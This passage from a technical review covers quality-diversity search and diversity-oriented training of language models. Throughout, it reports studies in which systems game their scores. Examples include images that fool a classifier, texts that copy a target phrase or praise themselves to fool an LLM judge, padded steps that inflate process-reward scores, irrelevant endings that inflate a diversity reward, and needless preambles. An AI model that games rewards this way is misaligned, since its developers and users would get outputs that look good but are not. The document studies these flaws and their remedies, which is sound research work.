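With padding, a search for the single highest score returns the long poem, whose true quality is 2. The archive also has that poem in one cell, but it keeps good poems in the other three. With self-praise, the archive loses the good poems in all four cells. The QD score rises from 28 to 40 while the total true quality falls from 28 to 12, and a person browsing the archive finds no normal poem for comparison.

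An archive therefore protects against a trick only if its axes separate the places where the trick works from the places where it doesn't. A developer who already knew about the padding could choose length as an axis, but could also correct the reward model directly. Without knowing the trick, a developer would choose the right axis only by luck.

Even confining a trick to one cell doesn't help if every other cell has a trick of its own.

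### Pictures that fooled a classifier

This happened in an early use of MAP-Elites. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures and scored them with AlexNet, an image classifier. AlexNet is a neural network trained on 1.3 million photographs to assign a picture to one of 1,000 classes, and it gives its confidence in each class. The archive had one cell per class, and the elite in each cell was the picture that received the highest confidence for that class.

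The pictures came from the same kind of small function networks as those on Picbreeder, where people had bred recognisable faces and animals. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that the classifier's confidence would also lead to recognisable pictures. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88 per cent, similar to that for real photographs, and some pictures scored above 99.99 per cent. But people couldn't recognise most of the pictures as members of their class.

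The pictures also varied widely. Each tended to contain whatever distinguished its class from the others, such as orange on blue for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball. These features were enough for the classifier, so the search was not rewarded for adding the rest of the object. An archive can therefore score highly and look diverse even when most of its pictures are failures.

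How easily the search fooled the classifier depended on how it made pictures. When the program altered individual pixels instead of function networks, the classifier's median confidence was only 22 per cent after 20,000 generations, although it still reached 99 per cent or more for 45 classes. Limiting what a generator can produce may therefore prevent some gaming, but the limit has to exclude gamed solutions without excluding good ones. The function networks could produce recognisable pictures, but the search still found unrecognisable ones.

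The archive wasn't the cause, because Nguyen and colleagues report the same result when they evolved pictures for one class at a time. They didn't publish those data, however. AlexNet is also far older than today's reward models, so its error rates are weak evidence about theirs.

### Texts that fooled a language model

QDAIF had a similar problem. Near the top of the range, readers' ratings stopped rising with the language model's scores, and Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. In the opinions test, all five elites that readers saw scored at least 0.995, so the search had ended up in the range where the score was least informative.

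Gaming was worse with a simpler score. In one experiment, Bradley and colleagues replaced the model's yes-or-no answer with a measure of how similar the generated text's embedding was to that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Many of the resulting texts nearly copied the phrase. Readers rated the texts 1.9 out of 5 on average across four versions of the search, compared with 3.2 when a language model did the scoring.

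The table shows five elites from one of these runs, ordered from the most negative opinion to the most positive.

| What the text does | Similarity score | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Calls vegetables gross | 0.625 | 3.5 |
| Claims to be an opinion piece | 0.820 | 1.5 |
| Tells the reader "You are an opinion piece" | 0.937 | 1.0 |
| Announces an opinion, then gives one | 0.807 | 2.5 |
| Calls eating vegetables a great way to live | 0.695 | 3.0 |

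The readers' ranking is exactly the reverse of the ranking by score. A search for the single best score would have returned the middle text, which readers liked least. The archive also kept better texts at both ends, probably because a strongly positive or negative text can't copy a neutral phrase so closely. This is the same kind of protection as in the padding example, and it is the best support here for the hopeful argument. But the evidence comes from five texts, each rated by two readers. In another run, which started without hand-written examples, no text was rated above 1.5.

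The axes can be gamed as well as the score. In a third run, the texts in three cells were close copies of the phrase, one with "not" added, one with "random" and one with "good". The added words changed the measured opinion enough to move the text to another cell, although none of the three texts gave a real opinion. A model rewarded for diversity could game that reward in a similar way.

Self-praise could also fool the language-model judge in several cells at once, as in the invented example. In one run without hand-written examples, the program searched for stories about a spy and a politician. In four of the five cells that readers saw, it had stored a short review praising a story, with remarks such as "The story is well written and has a lot of suspense." The judge scored these reviews between 0.977 and 0.998 for quality, but readers gave all four the lowest possible rating. The fifth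 text described a scene. The judge gave it the lowest score of the five, 0.881, while readers gave it the highest rating, 3.

### Has anyone compared gaming with and without an archive?

None of these studies made a controlled comparison. The closest evidence for texts comes from QDAIF's tests against quality-only search. The table gives averages for the five texts that readers rated for each method.

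| Test | Search | Model's score | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Quality only | 0.976 | 3.8 |
| Opinions | Archive | 0.997 | 3.2 |
| Stories by genre | Quality only | 0.831 | 2.9 |
| Stories by genre | Archive | 0.956 | 3.7 |

On opinions, the archive raised the model's score but lowered the readers' rating, as one would expect if it had increased gaming. On stories sorted by genre, it raised both. On stories sorted by ending, readers also preferred the archive's texts, by 4.8 to 3.9. With so few texts, some of these differences could be due to chance.

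The opinions result also points to a risk that the selection argument leaves out. If the score has a flaw, an archive may be better at finding it than quality-only search, because the archive's varied elites serve as stepping stones and can make it the stronger optimiser. Across five runs per test, QDAIF more often found a higher top score than quality-only search on opinions and on stories archived by ending, but not when the archive used both story axes.

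A direct test would be easy to design using the method of Gao and colleagues, who treated one reward model as the truth and optimised against smaller imitations of it. Researchers could run MAP-Elites and a quality-only search against the same imitation, with the same number of candidates, and compare the true scores of the results. They could also sort everything the quality-only search generated into the same cells, to measure how much of any difference came from breeding from an archive and how much came from merely keeping a varied set.

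### What coverage can guarantee

An archive can also collect a score's flaws, with each cell holding the worst flaw of one kind. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, did this for models that score each step of a solution to a maths problem. Developers use these process reward models to rank answers and train other models. The program started from a correct solution and looked for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the total score. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five edit sizes.

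Shihab and Afrin show that repairing the flaws in 96 per cent of an archive's cells does not reduce the severity of the worst flaw by 96 per cent. They made an artificial archive of 576 cells with known flaws, the worst of which had a severity of 1. They treated every cell that the search reached as repaired, which reduced that cell's severity to about 0.02.

| Cells repaired | Worst remaining flaw |
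|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Going from 55 to 82 per cent made no difference to the worst flaw, because the search hadn't yet reached the cell that contained it. What the share of repaired cells does limit is the average severity:

$$\text{average} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of repaired cells, $\varepsilon$ is the severity of the worst flaw left in them, and $U$ is the severity of the worst flaw in the other cells after the repair. With $\rho = 0.96$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $U = 0.62$, the average severity can't exceed about 0.04, although the worst flaw is about fifteen times that bound.

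Limiting the worst flaw requires knowing how far any possible flaw can be from one that somebody has tested:

$$\text{worst} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the greatest severity among the tested examples, $r$ is the greatest distance from any possible flaw to the nearest of them, and $L$ is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. Shihab and Afrin used values from a real model, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $L = 0.46$. The limit stayed at 0.48 whether they counted 5 or 20 of the 25 cells as tested, because some cell was always one step away from the nearest tested one. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25 as tested.

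They present these numbers as an illustration, not a guarantee, because they only estimated $L$ and measured distance between cells. Two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning, and a new kind of edit may not belong to any cell. An archive of poems has the same problem. Even if somebody checks the elite in every cell, another poem in the same cell may have a flaw that the elite lacks.

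### Finding and repairing flaws in real models

The most serious flaw Shihab and Afrin found depended on how step scores were combined. Suppose a solution has four steps with an average score of 0.7. Adding four harmless-looking steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.8, even if the final answer is now wrong. Using the lowest step score as the overall score prevents this, since adding steps can't raise the minimum.

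In a run on 107 school maths problems, the program found 44 such edits with the average and one with the minimum. On harder problems it found 19 with the minimum, but the largest raised the score by only 0.02, compared with 0.23 with the average. Changing the formula greatly reduced the flaw without making the solutions more diverse.

Searching for variety helped find different kinds of flaw. With 45 attempts per problem, a search for only the most severe flaw found flaws in 12 per cent of the cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 40 per cent. But random edits and trying every cell both reached 48 per cent, so MAP-Elites had no advantage over either on such a small grid.

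Shihab and Afrin then retrained the model on the flaws they had found and attacked it again on problems kept out of the retraining. The share of problems with a successful edit fell from 15 per cent to between 4 and 7 per cent. The largest increase in score fell from 0.33 to between 0.18 and 0.21, so more than half of it remained. Retraining on random edits, or on only the strongest ones, worked at least as well as retraining on the archive, so the repair came from the new training examples rather than their diversity. All the successful edits in the repair test were of one kind, so it doesn't show whether the repair would work against other kinds.

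### Several judges, new labels and human review

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Bradley and colleagues suggest this remedy for QDAIF, and Nguyen and colleagues had already tried it with pictures. When they evolved pictures for one classifier and tested them on another with a different design, the second assigned the same class to only about a fifth of them. But when they used the average confidence of three classifiers as the quality score, the search still reached an average of at least 90 per cent in 231 of the 1,000 classes. A second judge may therefore be more useful for checking the finished archive than as part of the score, because the search can't adapt to a judge that doesn't influence it.

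Even a separate judge may share the first one's weaknesses. Every edit that fooled one of the process reward models in the mean-score test also raised a second model's score, and 93 per cent of the edits that fooled the second also fooled the first. But the second model's scores rose by at most 0.005 in its own test, so many of these shared mistakes may be too small to matter.

New labels can correct a score that a search has learned to exploit, but the search may then find another flaw. Nguyen and colleagues added their fooling pictures to the training data as a separate class and retrained the classifiers. After 15 rounds of this with a network that recognised handwritten digits, evolution still produced unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. For the photograph classifier, one round cut the median confidence in such pictures from 88 to 12 per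 cent.

The retrained photograph classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the class for fooling pictures. It had learned to detect how a picture was made more than whether it was a good likeness. A reward model retrained on gamed poems could similarly learn to reject their style instead of the trick. The new labels should therefore include good poems in the same style.

People would have to supply such labels during the search, since new ways to game the score can appear at any time. QDHF already collects new similarity judgements as its solutions improve, but in the image test CLIP remained the quality score throughout. Renewing only the similarity judgements changes where the cells lie but does not fix any flaw in the quality score.

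The clearest practical benefit of an archive is that it leaves fewer texts for people to review. Dennler and colleagues measured 27 seconds for a comparable choice. At that rate, a person could check 400 elites in three hours, while all 2,000 candidates would take 15. Checking a random sample is faster, but works only for common flaws. If a fifth of the elites share a trick, a sample of ten has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one elite in 400 is flawed, the chance is 2.5 per cent. Reviewers can also miss a trick that works on people, such as the robot hand that only looked as if it were grasping a ball.

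Standard MAP-Elites stores one elite per cell, so a reviewer who rejects it has no replacement from that cell. Some versions of QDAIF store up to 100 texts per cell, so the reviewer could try the next one. But QDAIF selects those texts using the same score, so if a trick earned the top text its place, many of the others may use it too.

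## Can a model be trained to keep the diversity itself?

QDAIF generated 2,000 texts to fill one archive of spy stories, and a user who then wanted recipes would have to start a new search. A developer can instead train the model once to give varied, good answers to any request. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward variety, so some researchers now score answers in groups and give an answer a higher reward if it differs from the rest. Other researchers train the model on a quality-diversity archive.

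### Rewarding a group of answers

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, call their method Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). The model writes $k$ answers to each prompt, and training raises the average value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) \;+\; \alpha \ln\det(L + I) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}$$

Here $r(y_i)$ is a reward model's score for answer $i$, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. $L$ is a table of similarities between the answers' embeddings, $I$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to diversity. The determinant, det, is a single number that grows as the answers become less alike.

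For two answers with similarity $s$, the determinant of $L$ is $1 - s^2$, which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so one pair of duplicates would outweigh any reward. Adding $I$ to $L$ makes the determinant $4 - s^2$, whose logarithm stays between 1.10 and 1.39. The table compares the two versions for three invented pairs, with $\alpha = 1$ and no drift penalty.

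| Pair of answers | Total reward | Similarity | Score without $I$ | Score with $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies, both good | 1.8 | 0.95 | −0.53 | 2.93 |
| Different, one slightly worse | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.66 | 3.08 |
| Unrelated, one much worse | 1.4 | 0 | 1.40 | 2.79 |

Both versions rank the second pair highest. The pair with a much worse answer ranks last with $I$, but above the two good near-copies without it.

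Chen and colleagues prefer the determinant to the average distance between answers (one minus the cosine similarity) because a model can raise the average with only two ideas. If two of four answers are identical and the other two are their exact opposites, the average distance is 1.33, higher than the 1.00 for four unrelated answers. The determinant term is about 2.8 for the unrelated answers but about 1.6 for the two opposed pairs, which is no more than for four identical answers.

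This effect appeared when each model was asked 100 times to recommend a city. A model trained only on reward chose Tokyo 97 times. A model trained on average distance chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The model trained with DQO named 11 cities, although it still chose Budapest 45 times.

DQO also has to give each answer its own credit, which is the amount the diversity term would fall without that answer. If a group of answers names Budapest twice and Hanoi once, and the two cities' embeddings are unrelated, Hanoi gets a credit of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and each mention of Budapest gets $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

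The main tests used small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares DQO with training on reward alone and training on reward plus a bonus for less predictable wording (an entropy bonus). Scores for general instructions come from the reward model, and scores for school maths are the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Training | One answer | Best of ten | Unique four-word phrases |
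|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reward only | 5.65 | 8.39 | 64% |
| Instructions | Entropy bonus | 4.71 | 7.70 | 75% |
| Instructions | DQO | 5.92 | 8.74 | 69% |
| Maths | Reward only | 76.8 | 87.9 | 32% |
| Maths | Entropy bonus | 77.0 | 92.6 | 38% |
| Maths | DQO | 76.3 | 91.2 | 42% |

The gain in maths is clearest with ten attempts, where variety gives the model more ways to find the answer. The entropy bonus did slightly better with ten attempts but lowered quality on instructions. Small differences in the instruction scores aren't reliable, because the paper reports 5.92 in one place and 6.56 in another for the same DQO settings. The instruction scores also come from the reward model that guided the training, so they can't be used to tell whether the trained model learned to game it.

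Human judgement enters DQO through that reward model, which was trained on preference data that people and AI systems curated together. DQO measures difference with a ready-made embedding model, so nobody chose the axes of diversity.

In a small test, people compared four answers from each model on 18 prompts and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly they favoured DQO's answers as the more diverse set. The rating was above 0.5 for 17 prompts and exactly 0.5 for the other. They did not judge whether the answers were good.

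Chen and colleagues also report that these ratings correlate highly with those of GPT-4o-mini, the language model they used to judge diversity, but the correlation in the published ratings is only about 0.41. DQO's answers are more varied according to both the human and the model ratings, but the two sets of ratings agree much less on which prompts show the biggest difference.

### Right answers with irrelevant endings

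DQO used a reward model even for maths, where a program could check the final answer. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly worked out that a woman had 110 coins, then began an unrelated question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

The checker scored only the marked answer, so extra text did not lower the quality score. The embedding covered the whole response, so adding a different irrelevant ending to each one raised the diversity term. Four responses could solve the problem in the same way and still look varied. This games the diversity reward, and the only flaw it requires in the quality score is that the score ignores part of the text.

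The problem disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response, because irrelevant text then lowered the quality score. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the checker and multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the embeddings of the response and the prompt. The model got around this by adding text on a related subject, since embedding similarity shows whether two texts share a subject but not whether one answers the other. For example, after working out how long a man called Bobby spent on breaks at the office, the model made up a new problem about walking Bobby's dog.

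Removing everything after the marked answer before measuring diversity would stop this trick, but the model might then put the irrelevant text before the answer. Scoring the whole response is a more general remedy, but it works only when the irrelevant text lowers the reward model's score. The language-model judge in QDAIF also scored whole texts, and it gave high scores to reviews that merely praised a story.

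### A bar to clear before diversity counts

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method called Mode-conditioned Diversity Alignment (MoDA), which gives credit for diversity only to answers that meet a minimum quality. The title refers to a test in which the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times. The model trained with MoDA named 40 different shades, and the original model named 18.

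During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 3". The role numbers have no meaning at first, but each answer gets a higher reward if it differs from the other five, so the model can learn to answer differently under each number. This is called conditioning on a mode. A user can then supply several role numbers to get varied answers, or leave them out to get one ordinary answer.

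The reward for each answer is

$$\text{reward} = \mu \tanh\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{\sigma}\right) + 100\, g\, d \;-\; \text{penalties}$$

The score $s$ is a reward model's rating of the answer. The gate $g$ is 1 if $s$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the answer is from the most similar of the other five answers. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so the quality reward stays between $-\mu$ and $\mu$.

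The threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times, and the program calculates

$$\tau = \text{lowest} + a\,(\text{highest} - \text{average}), \qquad \sigma = c\,(\text{average} - \text{lowest})$$

from the five scores, where $a$ and $c$ are constants. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, with $a = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the threshold is 3.5 and $\sigma$ is 3. The table applies the formula to three invented answers, with $\mu = 1$ and no penalties.

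| Answer | Score $s$ | Distance $d$ | Quality reward | Diversity reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, but nearly a copy | 9.5 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 2 | 2.96 |
| Average and different | 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 20 | 20.46 |
| Nonsense | 1 | 0.45 | −0.68 | 0 | −0.68 |

The nonsense gets no credit for being unusual. In this example, four of the original model's five answers would pass the quality threshold. Once an answer passes, diversity counts for far more than further quality, so MoDA treats quality mainly as a minimum requirement. An archive, by contrast, keeps improving the elite in each cell.

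The penalties apply to answers that are too long, switch to another language, mention the role number, or break the required format. Each of these behaviors could make answers look more different without making them more useful.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, all answering without step-by-step reasoning. DARLING rewards the product of quality and diversity, and DivPO trains on pairs in which a rare good answer is preferred to a common poor one. Embedding distance and the trained classifier's score measure diversity on open-ended requests. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

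| Training | Embedding distance | Classifier's score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.132 | 0.400 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.203 | 0.430 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.410 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.472 | 73.2% |

MoDA leads on all three measures. Embedding distance more than tripled, but MoDA was trained to increase this kind of distance. The classifier's score, which training didn't use, rose by only 18 per cent.

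The accuracy figures come from single answers without role numbers, so they don't show whether the varied answers are good. Almost all of the gain came from three of the seven tests. On two of those three, the original model already did about as well when it reasoned step by step, so MoDA may have mainly taught it to use what it already knew.

Three other tests scored the varied answers themselves. The score rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on creative prompts, but fell from 4.03 to 3.80 on scientific hypotheses and from 4.25 to 3.96 on predicting follow-up research.

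Results with step-by-step reasoning are more worrying. MoDA's embedding distance reached 0.909, so two answers to the same request had an average similarity of about 0.09. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, randomly paired answers had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. The two studies may have used different embedding models, so the comparison is rough, but answers to the same request should share at least a subject. MoDA's score on creative prompts also fell, from 4.90 to 3.39. Some of these answers probably varied because they strayed from the request.

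Further tests, in which the models trained for half as long as the main one, support using the gate. When the researchers added quality and diversity together, with a weight of 10 on diversity, embedding distance reached 0.976 but accuracy with role numbers fell to 5.7 per cent. The gated version scored 71.6 per cent, with a distance of 0.257. Training with a single role gave a distance of 0.239, so the benefit in this test came mainly from the reward rather than the role numbers.

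The printed examples suggest the variety can be shallow. When the researchers asked six times for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contain the word "night".

The reward model also had a flaw that training exploited, which was that it favoured long answers. GLM-4-9B, another model the researchers trained, learned to open with needless preambles, and removing them raised its score on creative prompts by 20 per cent. The reward model's input included the preambles, unlike the checker's in the maths example, but the reward model did not penalise them enough.

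Human preferences enter MoDA through the reward model, as in DQO. The evaluation used language models, reward models and fixed tests, but no human judges.

### An archive as training data

*ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) fills an archive first and then uses it to train the model. The task is to turn a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A verifier program runs the query and compares the result with that of a reference query. This check determines which solutions are good, so the method doesn't need human preferences or a reward model.

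The search covers 1,000 questions and gives each its own archive:

1. The original model writes eight queries for each question, and the verifier discards the wrong ones.
2. A second language model, the labeller, studies correct queries and draws up a list of 24 approaches, such as nesting one query inside another.
3. The program picks an approach, preferably one missing from the question's archive. It asks the original model for a query of that kind and usually shows it a correct query that uses another approach.
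4. If the new query is correct, the program stores it in the cell for the approach it actually uses and for structural features, such as whether it joins tables. If the cell is full, the shorter query stays.

The program repeats the last two steps 64 times per question. In total it tried 72,000 queries, of which 38,139 were correct, and filled 2,708 cells. Moussa and colleagues used 1,500 of the stored queries, about two for each question represented, as training data.

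Training then combines reinforcement learning, which rewards correct new queries and has a weight of 0.95, with replay, which raises the probability of the stored queries and has a weight of 0.05. Like DivHF's loss, the replay loss is built from $-\ln p$, where $p$ is here the probability the model gives to the next piece of a stored query. Replay therefore pushes hardest where the model is close to losing an approach.

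Moussa and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and sampled 128 queries from it for each test question. They counted two correct queries as different strategies if their grammatical structure differed. The table shows results on new questions from BIRD, the question set that also supplied the training data.

| Training | Questions solved at least once | Correct strategies per question |
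|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL (gives more weight to hard questions) | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| Archive first, then reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| Replay of ordinary correct samples | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 9.1 |

Training on the archive before reinforcement learning had almost no lasting effect, because reinforcement learning then removed the variety. Replay throughout training preserved it. Most of the gain came from replaying correct queries of any kind, which raised the number of strategies from 3.0 to 7.4. Replaying the archive instead raised it to 9.1.

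The variety also helped with ambiguous questions. A request for the average earnings of poker players, for example, could mean calculating an average or looking up one already stored in the database. On a set of such questions, 128 attempts covered both meanings for 27.0 per cent with EliteReplay, 14.2 per cent with the best other training method and 4.2 per cent with reinforcement learning alone. The original model covered both for 37.0 per cent, so EliteReplay reduced the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. However, EliteReplay raised the share of BIRD questions the model answered correctly at the first attempt from 25.3 to 52.5 per cent.

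A verifier can still accept a wrong method. Moussa and colleagues give one query as an example of a correct strategy for finding the rarest element in a set of molecules. The query counts each atom once for every bond it has, so it finds the element with the fewest bonds, which happens to be the rarest element in that database. A search for unusual approaches could collect more wrong queries that return the right answer, but checking each query on several databases would catch many of them.

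People contribute their judgement mainly through the reference queries. The labeller chose and assigned the approaches during the search, and a fixed program counted the strategies during the evaluation. No people were asked whether the different strategies were useful.

### Training compared with searching

Training takes more computation at the start but less per request. For its main model, MoDA generated about 240,000 answers during training and 50,000 beforehand to set the thresholds, which together equal the number of texts in about 145 QDAIF searches. MoDA also has to update the model, which takes about two days on four high-end processors, while QDAIF needs extra calls to judge each text. After training, a user gets six varied answers from six requests.

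For a developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning, the extra computation can be small. DQO added at most about 7 per cent to the time per training step. EliteReplay added more, because it made 72,000 search attempts in addition to the roughly 102,000 answers generated during reinforcement learning.

An archive gives users much more control over the axes. Someone who wants spy stories with different endings can make the ending an axis, and can re-sort the stored stories if they later care about genre. DQO and MoDA fix their measure of difference before training, and changing it requires retraining. A MoDA user can ask for role 3 but can't know what will distinguish its answer. EliteReplay has named approaches, but they organise the training data and don't become settings that a user can choose.

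An archive is also easier to inspect, because every elite has a known place and an empty cell shows what is missing. A trained model shows its variety only when someone samples from it. EliteReplay produced 9.1 correct strategies in 128 attempts but 3.0 in 16, so a user who tries a few times will miss most of them. One person could still inspect its training archive, reviewing all 1,500 examples in 25 hours at a minute each.

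Search and training can both exploit flaws in a score. With search, the flaw may exist for only one request, and the user can discard that archive. Training favours tricks that work on many prompts, such as a needless preamble, and the model then repeats them in later conversations. But the developer may catch these habits before release, whereas each new search can find a new trick while the user waits.

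A developer could also combine the two by using a model trained for variety to write the candidates for an archive. This would give the archive a wider range of candidates, and the user could still set the axes and inspect the results. None of these papers tested this combination.
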